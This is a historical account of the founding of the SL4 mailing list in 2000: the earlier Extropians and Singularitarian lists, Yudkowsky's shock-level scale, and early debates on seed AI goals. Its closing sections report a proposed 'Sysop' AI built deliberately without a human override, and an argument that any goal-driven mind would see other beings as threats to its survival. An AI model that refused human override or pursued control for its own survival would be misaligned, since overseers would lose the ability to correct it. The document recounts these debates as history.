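# The founding of the SL4 mailing list, February 2000

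## The mailing lists that came before SL4

SL4 was an email discussion list that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, started in February 2000. He meant it for people already comfortable with the most extreme ideas about future technology, especially machines more intelligent than any human. The name is short for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of how extreme a future technology a person can consider calmly. Two other lists came before it. The Extropians list was open to almost any question about the far future, and Yudkowsky had opened a restricted list for practical work ten months before SL4.

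### Email lists and Onelist

In 2000, a subscriber to an email list wrote to a single address, and a program sent a copy to everybody else on the list. Replies worked the same way. The list's owner could let anyone join or approve each subscriber. On a moderated list, somebody read every message before it went out.

Running a mailing list usually took a server and some skill. Onelist, the free commercial service that hosted SL4 in its first months, provided the server and handled the technical work. Fletcher (2008), in *ONElist's 10 Year Anniversary*, recalled putting the site online on the night of 24 January 1998 and writing to one stranger in Norway who wanted to start a list. The next morning he found about twenty lists, most of them about lizards. Two years later Onelist had eight million registered users and more than 250,000 lists, according to *E-mail lists* (2000), a notice in the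 journal *Work Study*. Founders could control who joined their lists.

In exchange they put up with advertisements. A message sent to sl4@onelist.com on 12 March 2000 ends with a credit card offer. Greg A (2000) quoted the message in a reply on SL4 three weeks later. The offer links to eGroups, a competitor that was merging with Onelist, as Techdirt's *eGroups, OneList Merge* (1999) had reported the previous November.

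### The Extropians list

The Extropians list belonged to the Extropy Institute, an organisation of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the present limits of human life. At first only members of the institute and paying subscribers could read it. *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* (Burch, 1998) recounts that the institute dropped the fee around 1995 and that people joined who had never met the founders or each other.

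*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a 2026 post, puts the archive at some 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, on subjects from Mars and cryonics to morality and politics. It also repeats Wikipedia's list of notable members, which includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, who all worked on early forms of digital money.

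Yudkowsky thought highly of what these people had written. In June 1999, another subscriber told him that nobody had archived the early years. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, replied largely in capital letters, comparing the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. In his own *Re: Nextropians*, the institute's president, Max More (1999), told him to relax and explained that he had kept practically everything since the list began "in 1991 or 1992".

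Complaints about quality went back nearly as far. May (1996), in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, a message to the Cypherpunks list on cryptography, recalled that the Extropians had tried ratings for posters and quotas on posts in 1993, and that both had been worse than the noise. The dispute resumed in June 1999. More (1999), in *META: New horizons for the Extropians list*, suggested shutting the list down because it lacked quality and civility, and moving towards single-topic lists. Ust (1999), in *Re: Improving the Extropians list*, wanted to limit each subscriber to three posts a day. Morrow (1999), in *Re: Nextropians: Where R They Now?*, warned against idealizing the list's past, since it had also had argumentative and ill-informed subscribers in the early 1990s.

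Greg Burch, the institute's vice president, defended the list on other grounds in *Re: Nextropians* (Burch, 1999), calling it an incubator. He argued that many early members had left because they were now too busy building things, and that the list was where newcomers first met and judged transhumanist ideas. He wanted advanced discussion there too. But a list that serves both beginners and veterans has to keep returning to basics, such as the word "Singularity".

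### What "Singularity" and "seed AI" meant

People in this circle used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence arises and human minds can no longer predict the future. Yudkowsky defended this strict sense in a letter that *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a programmers' magazine, printed in March 2000. He objected to a columnist who had used the word for the rapid pace of technical change. He later reposted the letter on the Extropians list in *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001).

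The letter traces the word "singularity" from mathematics, where a function can go to infinity, to the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics break down. The novelist Vernor Vinge applied it to the future after trying to extrapolate technology in a straight line and finding that he could not write about a world with beings more intelligent than himself.

Other people then took up the word "Singularity" and began to draw graphs. Some compared the growth of computing power with an estimate of the human brain's power and arrived at 2035. Others, including Yudkowsky, speculated "half-seriously" about what would follow. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research. If AIs running on those computers then take over the research, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. Including the first two years, the intervals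 add up to four years, so in theory an infinite number of doublings fits into a finite time. Yudkowsky wrote that people then came to call any curve that went to infinity a Singularity, even one for world population, which has nothing to do with intelligence.

The looser sense of "Singularity" was still in use on the Extropians list in the month SL4 was founded. When someone asked for an explanation of the Singularity, a subscriber named Robert answered that it was the time when technologies grow so fast that the world looks very different each morning. Broderick (2000), in *Re: Singularity information*, replied on 12 February that sleep would have disappeared several years earlier. Neither mentioned greater-than-human intelligence in that exchange.

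"Seed AI" was Yudkowsky's own term, for the route by which he expected to get there. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, defined it on the Extropians list on 24 November 1999, in answer to a subscriber named Rob Harris who had dismissed the idea. The process runs as follows:

1. The AI understands its own source code, the text of the program that it consists of.
2. It can rewrite that code, and its overall architecture as well.
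3. It uses this ability to redesign itself to a higher level of intelligence.
4. With the new intelligence it redesigns itself again, better than it could have done before, and so on round the loop.

Yudkowsky named two points at which the loop would end. One was the limit of the available hardware. The other was the level of intelligence needed to create "rapid infrastructure", by which he meant nanotechnology, the construction of things atom by atom. A better program can get only so much out of a given machine. Nanotechnology looks more like a way past that limit, since an AI that could build with atoms could presumably build itself better computers, although Yudkowsky did not spell this out in the message.

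Harris asked what it would mean for a program to "understand" anything, which was a fair question because the definition relies heavily on that verb. Two days later, in *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) referred him to a section of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a long design document on the web.

Yudkowsky had already given part of his answer on 2 June, when another subscriber asked what surroundings such an AI would live in. In *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, Yudkowsky (1999) replied that it needed no simulated world, because code was the richest environment available to it. Asked whether he had started building, he said the project still lacked massive hardware, volunteers able to write a new kind of software, and a computing community with the will to do it. In the meantime, he was working on a new programming language.

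### The Singularitarian list

Talk could not supply the missing items, and Yudkowsky had already opened a list to look for them. He announced it to the Extropians on 5 April 1999 in *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999). "Singularitarians" were people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. The list's address was sing@onelist.com, and the name was kept short because Onelist put it in every subject line.

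He called the Extropians list the original parent of the new one and praised it at its best as "extremely intelligent people throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". But he had repeatedly heard complaints that it had too little discussion of what to do now, that nobody who talked there had the resources to do anything, and that there were too many poor posts. He started the new list in response to these complaints.

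In the announcement, Yudkowsky told readers that the list would open on 11 April 1999 and asked them not to post before then, but in the charter, which he pasted below, he gave the launch date as "Sunday, March 11th". The April date must be right, because 11 April 1999 was a Sunday and 11 March was a Thursday.

Nobody could join without Yudkowsky's approval. Applicants sent him a first post, a link showing why he should be begging them to join, or a short account of their projects, skills and references. He feared that enthusiasts with misspelt and impractical proposals would arrive first, argue with everything and drive the serious people away, so he promised to watch the list especially closely at the start.

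Yudkowsky wanted members who could bring time, brains, influence or money, and he would set the standards for admission by supply and demand. The movement had more brains than money, so he would relax the requirement of dedication enough to admit "any random millionaire" with a passing interest. People who had contributed nothing yet and had no scarce resources would face the strictest test. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a long strategy document that he revised into 2000 and after, shows why he wanted such people. He set 2010 as the target for a seed AI, and preferably 2005, because he thought that nanotechnological war might otherwise destroy humanity first. To be confident of getting to the Singularity, he wanted funding of roughly a hundred million to a billion dollars.

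Some Extropians worried that the list was only for the rich. In a second message, *Singularitarians policy*, sent on 9 April, Yudkowsky (1999) answered that volunteers, writers, students and researchers were also welcome, provided the quality stayed high enough for people whose time was valuable. Silent readers could join if they were trying to bring about the Singularity, but people who were only curious could not, because their presence would make others less willing to share business ideas. He was considering a weekly summary on the Extropians list for them. He kept a spelling test as a quick measure of "cluefulness" but excused non-native English speakers.

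To keep discussion practical he drew up a set of tags for subject lines. The fullest copy of *LIST: Singularitarians* has these:

| Tag | Purpose |
|---|---|
| MEME | Popularising the Singularity |
| BUSI | Companies to found, staff or seed money needed |
| TECH/BUSI | Technology as part of a business |
| PROJ | Projects without a company behind them |
| RES | Small resources, such as web space, on offer or in demand |
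| ARTICLE | A statement of opinion for the whole list |
| VOTE | Polls of the members |
| TRIBE | Conventions and other events |
| JOIN | A new member's introduction |
| RATN | An objection to an error of fact or logic |
| META | The list itself |

Yudkowsky deliberately left out a tag for technology alone. He limited discussion of an ARTICLE to one response and one reply from the author. Anyone who wanted to continue had to move to the Extropians list or write a counter-article of equal quality, at least a week after the first. He intended most posts to be announcements and did not want traffic for its own sake.

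The charter also has a list of "don'ts". Members were not to discuss whether a future is desirable in principle, techniques of personal improvement, philosophy, ethics and morality, or any question that did not bear on an immediate choice. The summary at the top rules out "discussion of the Singularity proper" as well. Yudkowsky sent philosophical and moral questions back to the Extropians, but he let members briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal. An ARTICLE could deal with general strategy, and members could argue normally about matters too sensitive for a public list. He also described his topic rules as one opinion, which proven members might set aside.

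It is unclear how the list fared after its launch. Members had to treat every message not marked "public" as semi-confidential, so outsiders would have seen little of even a busy list. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky still invited readers to join, and the invitation remains in a copy last modified in April 2001. He evidently considered the list open to new members in 2000, but the invitation doesn't show that anyone was posting.

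### Between the two lists

In 1999, the existing mailing lists did not suit people who took the Singularity for granted and wanted to argue about how it would go. On the Extropians list, such arguments competed with every other subject and with newcomers' questions. Robin Hanson had tried to keep the discussion in one place in September 1998 by holding a two-week open debate on Vinge's idea. In his introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he complained that such conversations rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it critically. The Singularitarian list's rules prohibited most such arguments.

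The idea that SL4 was founded to fill this gap is an inference from the rules of the older lists. Yudkowsky did not give this reason in any of these messages, and in the autumn of 1999 he was considering a very different kind of list. On 21 November he asked the Extropians for software that could run an encrypted mailing list (Yudkowsky 1999, *PGP-secure mailing list?*). The next day he added that he had not decided whether to start one (Yudkowsky 1999, *Re: PGP-secure mailing list?*).

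*Singularity mailing list* (den Otter, 1998) had advertised two other lists on Onelist, one on the nature of superintelligence and one on how to survive the Singularity. Splitting off a new list was ordinary. On 24 February 2000, *Deep Anarchy List* (Mann, 2000) announced another to the Extropians, on political theory.

The best support for the inference is a message Yudkowsky (2002) sent to the Extropians two years later, on 8 February 2002. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, he invited them to an online chat and described SL4 as a "topic focus" list that usually favored advanced topics over repeating the basics.

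## The shock levels, the charter and the first members

Yudkowsky set out the scale behind the name SL4 in his 1999 essay *Future Shock Levels*. He borrowed "future shock" from Alvin Toffler, who published a bestseller under that title in 1970. *How shocked will you be by the future?* (Hughes, 2011) recounts Toffler's argument that industrial society was turning into a "super-industrial" one and that the speed of the change would leave people disconnected and disoriented. Edge's *From Here and Back Again* (2010) quotes Toffler's summary of future shock as "too much change in too short a period of time".

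Toffler used the phrase for changes that people had to live through, while Yudkowsky applied it to technology that did not exist yet and that people had only heard described. According to Hughes, Yudkowsky had talked with many kinds of futurists and noticed that some prospects were too far out for one group but not for another. He was also interested in outsiders' reactions, and when he announced the Singularitarian list in April 1999, he promised its members some data on how the average Internet user responds to the Singularity.

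### The five levels

The essay gives examples of the technology at each level and of the people who are typically comfortable with it:

| Level | Examples | Who is at ease with it |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The technology of everyday life | The average person |
| SL1 | Virtual reality, living to be a hundred | Programmers, scientists, early adopters |
| SL2 | Medical immortality, exploring other planets, major genetic engineering | Science fiction fans |
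| SL3 | Nanotechnology, AI equal to a human, uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| SL4 | The Singularity, planet-sized computers, the complete redesign of minds | Singularitarians |

*Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a post discussed below, points out that the top level, SL4, follows from a single technology (superhuman intelligence), while the lower levels combine many.

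Yudkowsky meant the scale as a practical guide for explaining these ideas. He thought a speaker could usually go one level above the listener's own but should expect trouble beyond that. Someone still nervous about virtual reality could handle hearing about medical immortality, but nanotechnology or uploading would frighten them, even though they might believe what they were told.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology, recommended the scale to its readers in a notice titled *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*. Readers could place themselves at the level they could face with "calm acceptance", where lower levels seemed boring and higher ones "flaky". The notice calls the scale a tool of "memetic engineering", the deliberate shaping of ideas so that they spread. It also suggests that careful wording can move people to higher levels, and that the SL4 ideas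 in particular could be made friendlier to newcomers.

### One idea, two listeners

Two exchanges on the Extropians list show how the rule would work. The SL4 idea to explain is that people could redesign their own minds.

In *Nanotechnology*, a message from November 1996, Yudkowsky drafted a way to raise this idea in conversation after someone had said that nanotechnology would eliminate manufacturing. In that case, the draft continues, people could rebuild their minds too. They need not feel pain, their short-term memory need not be limited to seven items, and they could think millions of times faster. They could speed up their neurons, add new ones and rearrange them.

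This is one step up for a listener at SL3. They already accept machines that put atoms wherever someone wants them, and neurons are made of atoms. They can still raise many objections, for instance that nobody knew which rearrangement of neurons would make a better mind, but the conversation can continue.

The second listener is a young woman whom an Extropian named Clint O'Dell described in August 1999. O'Dell had been telling people about nanotechnology as Eric Drexler presents it in *Engines of Creation*, and reported that most were "scared to death of it". The woman concluded from his description that it would arrive within her lifetime, and told him she did not want to be here when it did.

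An SL3 idea had already shocked her, so she was at SL2 or below, and the redesign of minds was at least two levels above her own. By Yudkowsky's rule, O'Dell should have started lower, perhaps with medicine that stops ageing. He could then have described the tiny machines that might carry out the repairs, and only later their use on the brain. If he had started with rearranging her neurons, he would probably have frightened her more and learned nothing about what she thought of the idea.

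O'Dell asked the list how to counter this fear. Yudkowsky answered that he too found nanotechnology scary and did not want to be on the same planet when somebody developed it. He thought being frightened was less insane than being as naive as most researchers. This is awkward for the scale, since its inventor was afraid of a technology one level below the top. He could presumably still reason about nanotechnology while fearing it, whereas the woman only wanted to be elsewhere. The scale does not distinguish between judging a technology dangerous and being too disoriented to reason about it.

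### What the scale measures

O'Dell's listener also shows that the scale does not measure agreement. She believed in nanotechnology and was shocked because she believed in it.

Yudkowsky meant the shock levels to measure what a person could take in stride, not which ideas that person knew about. He explained this in October 2000, after a subscriber to the Extropians list suggested that New Agers score as high on the scale as Extropians but lack the discipline of critical thinking. Yudkowsky put New Agers at "around SL -3", because pyramids could still impress them. He conceded that nearly everyone used the levels to describe what fascinated people instead. He wrote that he generally let his audience decide such things and should probably revise the essay to match.

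Other readers interpreted the levels as degrees of belief. *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a later post on the discussion site LessWrong, treats a higher level as belief in more radical technology and points out that people's levels mostly go up. It presents this as a puzzle, because a rational forecaster who expected to raise an estimate tomorrow would already have raised it today, so estimates should move up and down unpredictably.

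The post's explanation is that people picture only the single most likely future. Suppose two futurists consider four technologies over the next hundred years: molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion. The first knows little and gives each a probability of 20%. The second knows more and gives them 70%, 8%, 1% and 1%. Both expect the same number of new technologies on average, since

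4 × 0.20 = 0.70 + 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.80.

But if each imagines only what is more likely than not, the first sees a future with nothing new and the second sees one with molecular manufacturing. Observers then place the first at SL0 and the second at SL3. The post argues that every level except SL4 would disappear if both had kept the whole range of possible futures in mind.

Several people who replied rejected the post's starting point. One compared a shock level to the fear of heights, since someone who stands at the edge of a cliff every day for a month can rationally predict being less afraid by the end. Another, a former Singularitarian, was comfortable discussing any scenario, however wild, without believing it would happen. These replies fit Yudkowsky's definition better than the post does, though the post may well describe how people actually used the scale.

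Understanding an idea is separate from being calm about it. In a later essay, *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, Yudkowsky traced failures of explanation to missing background knowledge. Bands of hunter-gatherers shared nearly everything they knew, so a speaker was rarely more than one step of reasoning away from a listener. Someone explaining a modern specialism may be many steps away. A person who finds the Singularity entirely unalarming may still lack the background to follow an argument about a program that rewrites itself.

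Selecting people for the mailing list by shock level would spare members the initial alarm. Yudkowsky had reason to value that, since he predicted in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) that the world would be "a madhouse" if the Singularity began in public and took longer than milliseconds. But the list would still need some way to find out what its members knew. And if people joined because SL4 ideas fascinated them, which is how Yudkowsky saw his readers using the scale, the list would attract enthusiasts more easily than calm sceptics.

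Enthusiasts may also come to think that the highest level is the correct one. The Foresight Institute warned its readers that it did not endorse any level as the correct one. Yudkowsky later argued in *Eutopia is Scary* that even a good future would shock today's people, but he rejected the idea that shocking people is a sign of being right.

### The founding

The first SL4 message went out on 6 February 2000, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*. Rice took the date from the archive's message index. The timeline does not give the message's sender or text.

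By 12 March, members were writing to sl4@onelist.com, and their messages had "[SL4]" in the subject line. No announcement of SL4 on another list has turned up. Yudkowsky had announced the Singularitarian list to the Extropians and asked them to forward his message to any friends who would make highly valuable readers. He may have begun SL4 more quietly, by writing to people he already knew, or the announcement may be lost.

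In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a former Extropians subscriber recalls posts in which Yudkowsky argued that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many shock levels above what they already know. According to the subscriber, Yudkowsky then started a list that "split off from extropians" so that people could discuss the most shocking ideas coherently. This fits the gap left by the two older lists, but the subscriber was writing more than twenty years later and cannot recall how he found the Extropians list. He also treats the shock levels as a measure of knowledge, which Yudkowsky said they were not.

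### The charter

No text of an SL4 charter from February 2000 has turned up either. The name is the best evidence from the time, because it told prospective members what sort of person the list was for. Otherwise there are two later descriptions. In April 2001, Arctic Fox (2001), a subscriber who signed himself Paul, told the Extropians what SL4 had recently been discussing. In his chat invitation of February 2002, Yudkowsky contrasted SL4 with a "free speech" list. Set against the Singularitarian charter of 1999, they look like this:

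| Point | Singularitarian list, April 1999 | SL4, from later descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To bring about the Singularity as fast as possible | To discuss advanced topics without repeating the basics (2002) |
| Topics | Practical projects and immediate choices | An open-source seed AI, public reaction to the Singularity, how the Singularity Institute should handle the media (2001) |
| The Singularity itself as a subject | Excluded | Included (2001) |
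| Admission | Yudkowsky approved each applicant | No rule known for 2000; in 2002 he invited any interested Extropian to the list's online chat |
| Control of discussion | Subject tags and limits on replies | Moderation (2002) |

The largest difference between the two lists is that Yudkowsky wanted the Singularitarians to do things, whereas SL4 was for talk. A shock level is a reasonable entrance requirement for talk, since meeting it takes no work and doesn't show whether a person is useful. The lists still overlapped. The media question that SL4 was discussing in 2001, for example, would have suited the Singularitarians' MEME tag.

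It is uncertain how much of the second column applies to February 2000. The Singularity Institute, the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, did not exist until July of that year, so its dealings with the media cannot have been an original topic. Moderation may also have started later. The preference for advanced topics is the most likely to date from the founding, because the list's name implies it.

### The first members

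Apart from Yudkowsky, only two people are known to have been on the list in its first two months, and neither appears before its sixth week. One signed himself "patrick" and gave an address at kia.net. On 12 March he sent the list a *Washington Post* article about the computer scientist Bill Joy's fear of new technologies, without commenting on it or saying anything about himself.

The other is Greg A, who replied on 2 April. He signed as chief executive of Fact Technologies LLC, whose slogan was "Giving Business A Mind Of Its Own", and listed telephone numbers with Californian area codes. He used the reply to promote his company's technology. His working example of what he called social automation was a telephone answering service that he rated as competent as a high-school intern. He mentioned Vernor Vinge, so he knew something of the literature. But an automated secretary is hardly a Shock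 Level Four idea, so if Yudkowsky was selecting members by shock level in those weeks, he was not doing so very strictly.

Longer lists of early members come from memory. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* mentions Hal Finney, Christine Peterson, Max More, Eric Drexler, Ben Goertzel and Robin Hanson as the big names of the period, but the writer is not sure which of them were on SL4. Several were prominent Extropians, and someone who read both the Extropians list and SL4 could easily confuse their members after two decades.

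At some point, SL4 members adopted the custom that newcomers post a short account of their background under the heading JOINING. Wei Dai, who ran another mailing list about the theory that all possible universes exist, copied the idea. In a message preserved in a reply by a subscriber, Wojcik, Dai complained that posters often assumed training in a field he could not identify, and that it was hard to tell an expert from a crank. With JOINING posts in the archive, a puzzled reader could look up what background a writer was assuming. Dai credited SL4 with the idea and posted the first introduction himself, describing himself as a cryptographic engineer with a degree in computer science.

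The surviving copy of this exchange has no date, so it does not show that SL4 had the custom in February 2000. Yudkowsky had certainly thought of it by then, since the Singularitarian list had its JOIN tag. He may have carried it over to SL4 at the start, or members may have revived it once the list had too many strangers. No JOIN post from the opening weeks has been found.

### The state of the archive

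The archive has moved at least twice. In April 2001 it was on a site called Sysopmind, where Arctic Fox directed readers to a folder named "current". The name suggests that older messages, perhaps those from the Onelist months, were stored separately. The archive later moved to the list's own site, and Wei Dai now hosts a mirror.

The message numbers in the mirror do not follow date order. Greg A's reply from April 2000 is number 21261, but a newsletter sent to the list four years later, the Singularity Institute's *The SIAI Voice* (2004), is number 8569. The most likely explanation is that somebody added the Onelist messages after the rest. A line at the foot of Greg A's message supports this, as it shows that the archiving program generated the page on 17 July 2013.

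The index by date is the better starting point for finding the founding, because the lowest-numbered messages probably come from a later period. For the same reason, the numbers can't be used to count the messages missing from early 2000. No text has turned up from the five weeks between the message that Rice dates to 6 February and patrick's newspaper article.

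## What was argued in the first weeks: seed AI, the Singularity and the goals of an AI

The earliest SL4 discussion found so far is a newspaper article, sent on 12 March 2000, and one reply. Yudkowsky's views from those weeks survive on the Extropians list, where he spent much of late February and March arguing about what goals an AI would have and whether anyone could control it.

### Bill Joy's warning on SL4

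Bill Joy, the subject of patrick's article, was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and was about to publish a long essay in *Wired*. Joy feared that new technologies could cause "something like extinction" within two generations. Intelligent robots, microscopic machines and engineered organisms might all copy themselves, and he thought recalling them would be as hard as eradicating every mosquito. They were also easier to obtain than nuclear weapons, so he worried more about rogue individuals than rogue states. When the reporter asked how he would stop this, Joy had no clear answer.

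Greg A told SL4 on 2 April that he wanted to extend humanity's control of the universe through successive waves of automation, while holding the growth back enough to preserve "our essential humanity". As a safeguard, his "social automation" would replicate only through voluntary business between people. That might keep his own products in check, but it would not restrain the rogue individual Joy described, who would not need to do business with anyone. No further reply has turned up.

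On the evening of 12 March, Yudkowsky reopened an old argument with den Otter on the Extropians list. Den Otter, who had earlier advertised a list on how to survive the Singularity, had just written that a more realistic vision of the future was entering the mainstream, probably with Joy's essay in mind. Both men agreed that advanced technology might kill everyone, but they disagreed about whether an AI was the best protection or the worst danger. Yudkowsky's position grew out of views he had held for at least a year.

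### An AI without initial goals

On 25 February 1999, Yudkowsky replied to Nick Bostrom on the Extropians list that he could build an AI with no initial goals, and would do so for simplicity.

He reasoned that an AI's choices follow from its reasoning. A system that can examine its own thinking, handle abstractions and learn rules from experience can also reason about choices. It might conclude that morality is objective or subjective, or believe whatever its programmers told it. To make it choose differently, they would have to give it different reasons. He compared this with anger, which makes a person want to hit somebody and also lowers their opinion of that person. Emotions can control people because they come with a whole way of seeing the world. Since a bare list of goals lacks this, he expected a superintelligence to pay little attention to the goals it started with.

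He also expected choices to change as intelligence grew, even if only in "the third decimal place", and called an absolutely constant goal system a chimera.

Yudkowsky said that all this held whether or not morality was objective. But if there is no objective morality, it is hard to see what standard an AI without goals would use to make choices. A year later, he was planning for the possibility that morality was not objective.

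### Informed consent: the exchange with Fabulich

Yudkowsky (2000), in *Informed consent and the exoself*, put a puzzle to the Extropians on 21 February. Suppose someone wants to live inside a simulated world without knowing that it is simulated. How can they give informed consent? He suggested two answers:

- **Subjunctive consent:** the person has consented if, on learning the truth at any moment, they would choose to go back in.
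- **Overlay consent:** part of the person's mind stays aware of the truth, while the feelings and memories of the character they are playing form as if the world were real.

He did not want to program either answer into an AI, because nobody could foresee every such problem. He wanted a mind that would come up with solutions this good by itself. He said he had thought about this because he might be one of the people who set the seed AI's "default motivations", in case there was no "forced solution". In 1999 he had wanted to leave initial goals out.

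Dan Fabulich, a subscriber with a Yale address, answered the same evening and proposed writing human moral intuitions into the AI in the form "Maybe X is right", with a probability well below 100%. The AI could override these intuitions if it had a reason to, unlike the fixed laws of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. Alternatively, the programmers could wait until the AI understood moral ideas, tell it what they believed, and let it work out the probability.

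Yudkowsky preferred a goal system that was "comparative" rather than quantitative. The programmers would enter the statement "The humans want you to do X", which would decide the matter if all else were equal. Otherwise the AI could ignore it.

To illustrate the difference, suppose an AI looking for a cure can test a drug today on a simulated copy of a patient without asking her, or ask her first and lose a day. Losing the day subtracts 5 points, and using the copy without consent subtracts 100 if consent matters.

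Under Fabulich's plan, the programmers might give "consent matters" a probability of 10%. The expected loss from not asking is then 0.10 × 100 = 10 points, which is more than 5, so the AI asks. At 1% the expected loss is only 1 point, and the AI goes ahead without asking. The decision changes at 5%, so it depends heavily on a probability that somebody has to guess.

Yudkowsky's plan does not require that number. The AI knows that the humans want it to ask first. If it has no other reason to prefer either course, it asks, even when the stakes are small. If it has found an independent reason to avoid the day's delay, it can ignore what the humans want, even when the harm is serious. If it wants to avoid the delay only because humans want a cure, two human wishes conflict, and the rule as he stated it does not rank them.

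In his system, human wishes would therefore govern the AI completely if it found no objective morality, but might count for nothing if it did. Fabulich's version gives them some weight in both cases.

### An "invariant of reality"

Fabulich pointed out that if the AI's main job was to work out what it ought to do, its builders could leave the question of informed consent to the AI as well. Yudkowsky replied that he was hoping the answers were "an invariant of reality" and that the AI could extract them from it. If so, every sufficiently intelligent mind would arrive at the same morality, since an invariant stays the same whoever measures it. He added, "I hope. I don't know." He also wanted to avoid any design that would damage the AI if human moral intuitions turned out to be wrong.

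If there was nothing to extract, he would still need an AI that interpreted human wishes sensibly. He feared "crystalline" reasoning, which follows an instruction logically to a dumb conclusion. He thought humans are resilient because many drives of roughly equal strength act on them at once. He proposed asking the AI to design itself to withstand its own errors of fact and reasoning, possibly by simulated evolution or deliberate design. After that, the programmers could perhaps tell it to do what they wanted and not to do anything stupid.

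Fabulich objected that an early AI would be stupid, though methodical, and that people who burned heretics had also been rigorous and methodical. Yudkowsky distinguished two kinds of stupidity. Passive stupidity consists of honest mistakes caused by misleading evidence, too little processing power or crystalline reasoning. Active stupidity evolved for a purpose, such as rationalizing a false political position. An AI that had not evolved might well lack active stupidity. But passive stupidity would be enough to spoil Yudkowsky's plan, because the AI would have to design its protection against errors while it was still unprotected.

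They also disagreed about where the AI would learn what humans are like. Fabulich argued that people get much of this knowledge from millions of years of evolution, and that nobody can deduce "taxes and tapioca pudding" from the need for a goal. Yudkowsky thought an AI could get equally rich material from mathematics or from simulations. Fabulich replied that you must already know a good deal about how something behaves to simulate it. Yudkowsky did not address this in his next message.

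Fabulich had been reading an early version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, Yudkowsky's design document, and cited its discussion of messages that programmers could load into an AI to speed up its development. Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, announced version 2.0a on 18 May. In the older version he discussed David Marr's model of human vision, in which the brain builds intermediate layers between a flat image and a solid object. He told a subscriber in June 1999 that a seed AI needed something similar for computer code. On 26 March 2000 he was still trying to work out how to write a goal system.

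### The Sysop

By 12 March, Yudkowsky (2000) had a job in mind for such a system. His Extropians message of that day, *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, described a "Sysop Mind", named after the system operator who runs a shared computer. It would have "momentum", a set of instructions that it would carry out for lack of anything better to do.

The Sysop's instructions would include offering den Otter the chance to upload himself and grow into a superhuman mind, and stopping that mind from harming anyone. To prevent harm, the Sysop would have to stay more intelligent than den Otter. It would also have to either maintain overwhelming physical defences or let him act on the outside world only through an interface it controlled. Yudkowsky thought the interface more likely and doubted that it would feel restrictive.

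Den Otter called superhuman AI "Russian roulette" and would use it only when there was nothing left to lose, such as if runaway nanomachines were already consuming the planet. He preferred to upload a group of people at the same time. An ordinary, "dumb" computer would run the procedure after tests on rodents, dogs and monkeys. The uploaded people could then leave in separate space capsules, or share one machine and fight or merge there.

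Yudkowsky listed what the two agreed on. AI motivations were "a coinflip", in that the AI might be nice or might wipe everyone out. "Coinflip" here meant that nobody knew which, not that the odds were 50%. They also agreed that nobody can coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code, and that it was unknown whether such minds acquire their own motives or run on momentum.

Den Otter asked who would monitor the Sysop. He compared it with a government that implants chips in people to stop them harming each other, which the Extropians would have hated. Yudkowsky answered that humans evolved to be corruptible and an AI did not. He had considered giving the programmers an override but decided against it, because he thought the anxiety it would cause in society was worse than the danger of not having one. He argued that if the Sysop did not turn on people in its first few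 hours, they would be safe forever. Den Otter replied that such a mind might do thousands or even millions of years of thinking in a few hours, which left it enough time to change.

Den Otter made his most general argument on 18 March. He argued that a mind with any goal must survive to pursue it, that survival requires control over its surroundings, and that other intelligent beings reduce that control, so any such mind would treat them as possible threats. Yudkowsky called this reasoning "stupid" several times. He apologised to den Otter and the list that evening, explaining that he had meant the reasoning was too poor for a mind that intelligent. If a Sysop seeks to survive in order to protect humans, it makes no sense for it to destroy them to survive.

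This is a good answer as long as the Sysop keeps its original goal. Den Otter had already said his real fear was that it would drop the goal, through a glitch or for a reason humans could not foresee. Yudkowsky conceded that worries about other ultimate goals were legitimate. He was now relying on something close to the constant goal system he had called a chimera, and he expected later revisions to affect only "the sixth decimal place".

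### Thirty per cent and a tenth of one per cent

On 14 March, Yudkowsky reduced the dispute to a comparison of two probabilities. He gave a Sysop at least a 30% chance of working, and any one person at most a 0.1% chance of surviving by uploading without a Sysop. He told the Extropians to "think like an AI" and ask which number was larger. He hoped for a consensus among all the leading Extropians and their organisations. A subscriber called sayke answered with 70% for uploading and 0.1% for the Sysop, admitted making up the numbers, and asked where Yudkowsky's came from.

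Yudkowsky replied to den Otter the next day that he had pulled the 30% "out of thin air". He got the 0.1% by assuming that a thousand people upload, that each has an equal chance of being the first to gain a lead in improving themselves, and that whoever does so defeats the rest.

The figure therefore depends on the size of the group. The same reasoning gives each person 10% in a group of ten and 33% in a group of three, which is slightly more than his figure for the Sysop. When den Otter objected that the group would probably be much smaller than a thousand, Yudkowsky answered that a smaller group would be less likely to obtain the nanotechnology it needed. That is a sensible reply, but it relies on a practical judgement, so the argument from symmetry is no longer enough on its own.

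He later defended a probability of 10% to 70% for the Sysop. He argued that going above 70% would mean ignoring how little anyone knew, as well as the Fermi paradox, which asks why nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations. Going below 10% would require more than 90% confidence that either hostile goals would be forced on the AI from outside or nobody could give it stable goals at all.

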